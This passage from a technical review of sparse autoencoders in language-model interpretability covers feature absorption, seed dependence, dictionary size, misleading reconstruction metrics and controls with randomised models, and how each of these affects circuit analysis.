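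Training doesn't guarantee that the error terms will be unimportant for a task. Dorrell shows that even an optimal dictionary can leave out a feature that varies widely while the learned features are off. A stronger sparsity penalty lets it leave out more. In the IOI experiments, SAEs missed names that the model needed.

### General features with gaps

A feature with a clear label can also fail to fire where the label applies. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption. It happens when one property implies another. For example, if a word is "short", it must start with S.

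Training favours it because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and the rest of the meaning of "short" are perpendicular directions, $s$ and $w$, each of length 1. An SAE could represent "short" with two features, each with activation 1, for a total of 2. Or it could use a single feature with direction $(s + w)/\sqrt{2}$ and activation $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both give the same reconstruction, but the second has fewer active features and a smaller total activation. The "starts with S" feature can then be inactive on "short".

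Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four synthetic features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing in those cases, and the specific feature's latent also included the general feature's direction.

They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. The model had to name the first letter of a word, and a feature in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It didn't fire on "short", but a feature for that specific word did. The "short" feature's cosine similarity with a probe for starting with S was only 0.12, about a fifth of the general feature's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) But the "short" feature was about five times as active on this word as the general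 feature was on other words, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating the "short" feature had a large effect on the model's answer, but if they first removed its component along the probe, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. It is more troublesome than feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides a broad feature into narrower ones. For example, one Gemma SAE had separate features for words starting with a lowercase and an uppercase L. A circuit then needs two nodes instead of one, but both are easy to recognise. With absorption, the general feature fails to activate on some words it should cover. These exceptions can be almost any words, and the feature's label doesn't reveal them.

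Chanin and colleagues expect this to make circuits much larger than they appear. A later case study looked for the problem in prompts about words starting with E, using a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features in layer 5. Each prompt gave solved examples, such as "Tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a word starting with E. For each feature, the researchers multiplied its activation by the gradient of the score for "E" relative to other letters, and averaged the results over 5,000 prompts. Two features had averages about ten times as high as any other, so a small circuit would probably keep just those two. Yet on about 20% of the prompts, including one with the token "Env", a different feature had the highest value.

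Averaging makes such a feature easy to miss, as with the chess features that each covered only some positions. If each missing feature covered a different ten of the 1,000 failures, the circuit would need 100 more nodes to cover them all.

Absorption may not be the main cause of these failures. A feature that has absorbed "starts with E" should share part of its direction with the general features, as the "short" feature did with the probe. In the case study, only 6% of the omitted features had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either of the two main features, compared with nearly a quarter of all features in the dictionary. The model may instead compute the answer in other ways on particular words.

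The researchers also got the 20% figure by comparing attribution scores and did not ablate everything outside the two-feature circuit, so the figure doesn't measure a loss of faithfulness. The two main features might still have been enough for the right answer on many of the prompts they counted as failures.

### Different seeds, different features

If SAE features were the model's own units, retraining the SAE should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize the pairs' overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

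SAEs trained on the same MLP block in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 features. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a block in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Even across nine SAEs for the Pythia block, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the others. Overlap was lower in larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. TopK SAEs overlapped less than SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty.

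Features without a counterpart were harder to interpret on average, but some were very clear. One was described as firing on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a judge model given that description scored 0.865 at identifying where the feature fired. A dictionary trained with another seed would leave this feature out, so no circuit built from that dictionary could include it.

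*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two TopK SAEs can disagree completely even when both are perfect at reconstruction. Suppose the activations vary only along one direction $v$, and let $u$ and $u'$ be perpendicular to $v$ and to each other. One dictionary could contain

$$d_1 = 0.50\,v + 0.87\,u, \qquad d_2 = 0.50\,v - 0.87\,u .$$

If both features have activation 1, the $u$ parts cancel and the sum is exactly $v$. A second dictionary could use $u'$ instead of $u$ and work equally well. But each feature in the first dictionary has a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with each feature in the second, so Paulo and Belrose's test would count none of them as shared.

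The same example shows how a dictionary can affect an ablation experiment. Setting $d_1$ to zero leaves $0.50\,v - 0.87\,u$. The model receives a large component along $u$, which its own activations never contained. This artificial component could cause part of any change in the output, and a researcher might wrongly treat the whole change as evidence of what the model uses $d_1$ for.

A penalty on an SAE's total activation would favor a single feature along $v$, because the total would be 1 instead of 2. That may be one reason Paulo and Belrose found SAEs with this penalty more consistent than TopK SAEs.

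Even with the same dictionary, two encoders can activate different features on the same input. For example, if four feature directions satisfy $d_1 + d_2 = d_3 + d_4$, an encoder can represent the same model activation with either pair. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that for some dictionaries, there is always another equally accurate encoder that activates different features on some inputs. They also prove that the dictionary and the feature activations are both nearly unique if reconstruction is accurate, features that occur together have sufficiently distinct directions, and those features occur in varied combinations.

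### How much of a circuit would survive retraining

Seed dependence matters less for circuits if the unstable features have little effect on the model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is higher than the earlier figures, but the dictionaries were smaller and the test compared only decoder directions.

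Most features were either stable, reappearing in nearly every SAE, or unstable, reappearing in almost none. The researchers compared the two groups by removing features from the SAE's reconstruction before passing it to the model. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features fire less often, but removing the stable features still harmed the model's next-token predictions much more. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as parts of words and punctuation.

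These results suggest that the strongest nodes in a feature circuit are more reproducible than the dictionary as a whole. But the results are for prediction on general text, and a particular task could still depend on unstable features. Neither study that compared seeds built circuits from several dictionaries to check whether the same nodes appeared.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different SAEs spanned similar subspaces, as if each SAE had used different axes for the same region. A researcher might therefore be able to show that a model uses a certain subspace for a task even if the individual features within it depend on the seed. The subspace would be a more reliable circuit unit than a single feature, but it would be larger and probably harder to label.

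Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many of the transcoder features that recur across seeds are close copies of single MLP neurons, which are already available without a transcoder. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in a transcoder trained with another seed, and 78% of those also matched a neuron. With a million features, about 22,000 recurred and only 48% of those matched a neuron, so their conclusion that only neuron-like features recur is too strong for their largest transcoders.

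High faithfulness shows that the nodes in a circuit are enough to preserve a behaviour, but not that the model divides its computation into those nodes, since another dictionary might divide it differently and score just as well. Hidden neurons exist independently of any dictionary, but they don't necessarily each have a separate role.

### No natural dictionary size

Larger dictionaries could in principle converge on one complete list of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for such a list. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further.

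Moving features from larger SAEs into smaller ones tests whether the smaller SAEs are complete. In experiments mainly on eight GPT-2 Small SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, some additions made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated what the smaller SAE already represented. Others improved it, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

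"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether features can be divided by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" described each of the first SAE's 49,152 features with about four of its own 2,304 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people, German and words starting with E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decomposition was incomplete.

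The researchers use three colours and three shapes to illustrate the problem. A small SAE could learn six features, one for each colour and shape. A larger SAE could learn nine, one for each combination. The larger SAE is sparser because each coloured shape activates one feature instead of two.

The larger dictionary gives a smaller circuit for a single prompt but a larger one across many prompts. For one prompt about a blue square, the circuit has two nodes with the small dictionary and one with the large. Over prompts covering every combination of colour and shape, it has six nodes with the small dictionary and nine with the large. If the model processes colour and shape separately, the larger dictionary also hides this.

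Dorrell shows that feature splitting has no natural stopping point. An optimal dictionary with enough features can represent each activation using a single feature that points directly at it. Leask and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the dictionary size that works best for the task.

So far the effect on circuit scores looks smaller than these arguments imply. Dictionary size made little difference to Arora and colleagues' agreement circuits, perhaps because grammatical number is simple enough for even the smaller dictionaries to capture well. Larger dictionaries did better in the board-game tests, which covered many more properties.

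### Good scores from flawed dictionaries

Researchers often choose among SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given level of sparsity. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that this can lead them to discard the right dictionary. In synthetic data, SAEs that used fewer active features than the data contained learned mixtures of the true features, which gave better reconstructions than the true dictionary at the same sparsity. If two features often occur together and the SAE can use only one, a blend of the two reconstructs the activations better than either feature alone.

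*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found an even larger gap between reconstruction and recovery. In a synthetic test with 3,200 true features, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of those three, recovered three features. The fourth design, an ordinary TopK SAE, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version of the test, where some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs recovered 7–9%.

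An SAE can also change which features look important. In an example from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), three features have true activations of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the SAE assigns them 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature now ranks below the weakest, and the third appears inactive. Attribution scores depend on these activations, so a circuit built from those scores could leave out the feature that mattered most.

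Averages over a whole dictionary can hide a further problem. Suppose 99 of 100 features are clear, but the remaining one accounts for 30% of the total activation. The dictionary is 99% interpretable if every feature counts equally, but much less so for someone trying to explain a typical activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measure a feature's dominance on each input as

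$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|} .$$

In an evaluation of hundreds of SAEs, the most dominant features were systematically less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. The ten features that fired most often typically supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, and more than 30% in some SAEs. In GPT-2 Small, sparser SAEs usually had more dominant features, so reducing the number of active features may increase reliance on a few that are harder to interpret.

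Zhang and Wang warn that these features could distort circuit tracing. The risk is greater for scores based on a feature's whole activation than for paired prompts, which exclude features that are equally active on both.

### SAEs for models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed another weakness of interpretability scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and, as a control, on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They then used a language model to describe the features and score the descriptions.

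In Pythia-6.9B, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained one. In a further control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance. Trained and random models differed more clearly at smaller sizes, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer model.

A likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about which word it received, so an SAE can find a feature for that word and a judge can easily describe it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models, but mostly remained specific to one or a few in random models.

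This problem affects a circuit's faithfulness score less, because a randomised model can't choose the right verb and so has no performance for a circuit to preserve. But a circuit can be faithful because of a few important nodes, while other nodes have readable labels that reflect little of what the model learned. Comparing the ratings with those of features from a randomised model would show how much the labels' readability depends on what the model learned.

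Random dictionaries are a different control, because they leave the model intact but remove what the SAE learned. They did much worse than trained dictionaries in the IOI editing test but about as well on city attributes. The agreement studies compared features with neurons but not with random dictionaries. Adding that comparison, with and without error terms, would show how much of the features' advantage comes from the directions the SAE learned.

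### Whether better training solves the problem

Defenders of features can argue that many of these faults belong to current SAEs and not to features in general. The results on IOI improved when researchers replaced baseline SAEs with gated and TopK ones, and several newer methods address the faults more directly:

- The nested dictionaries in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* kept general features active alongside specific ones in a synthetic test, while those of a standard SAE went silent.
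- *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each feature's encoder and decoder together during training, which made both ReLU and TopK SAEs more consistent between seeds.
- *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best few features on each input. The method recovered synthetic dictionaries almost perfectly.
- Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK design to allow negative activations, among other things, and improved both stability and reconstruction.
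- Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many SAEs and kept the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one.

These results make it unlikely that the instability in the earlier studies is a property of all dictionaries. Absorption and splitting may be harder to remove. Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary under the standard objective can't contain a feature that turns on only while another is active. If a "labrador" feature fires only when a "dog" feature does, training will remove the overlap by splitting or absorption. More computation or data would bring an SAE closer to that solution, so preventing splitting and absorption requires changing the objective, as Matryoshka SAEs do.

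Dorrell also checked about 3,700 features of a GPT-2 SAE and found no pairs that broke this rule on the kind of text used for training, but some pairs broke it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. So a dictionary can suit its training data but not the prompts in a circuit study, which is a reason to check it on those prompts first.

A design that fixes one fault may not fix another. Matryoshka SAEs handled the synthetic hierarchy well, but they were among the designs that recovered only 7–9% of the features in the *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* test. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly warns in its subtitle that "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

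Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in attribution graphs, the type of transcoder can determine whether features or neurons perform better. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that published studies differ on whether transcoders or SAEs are better, and that the Gemma Scope release reported transcoders doing worse than MLP-output SAEs in all six layers it tested.

To find out whether the newer designs give better circuits, researchers could train each one with several seeds on the same MLP outputs and repeat the agreement test. They would need to report faithfulness without error terms and how many nodes appear under every seed, alongside the results for hidden neurons.
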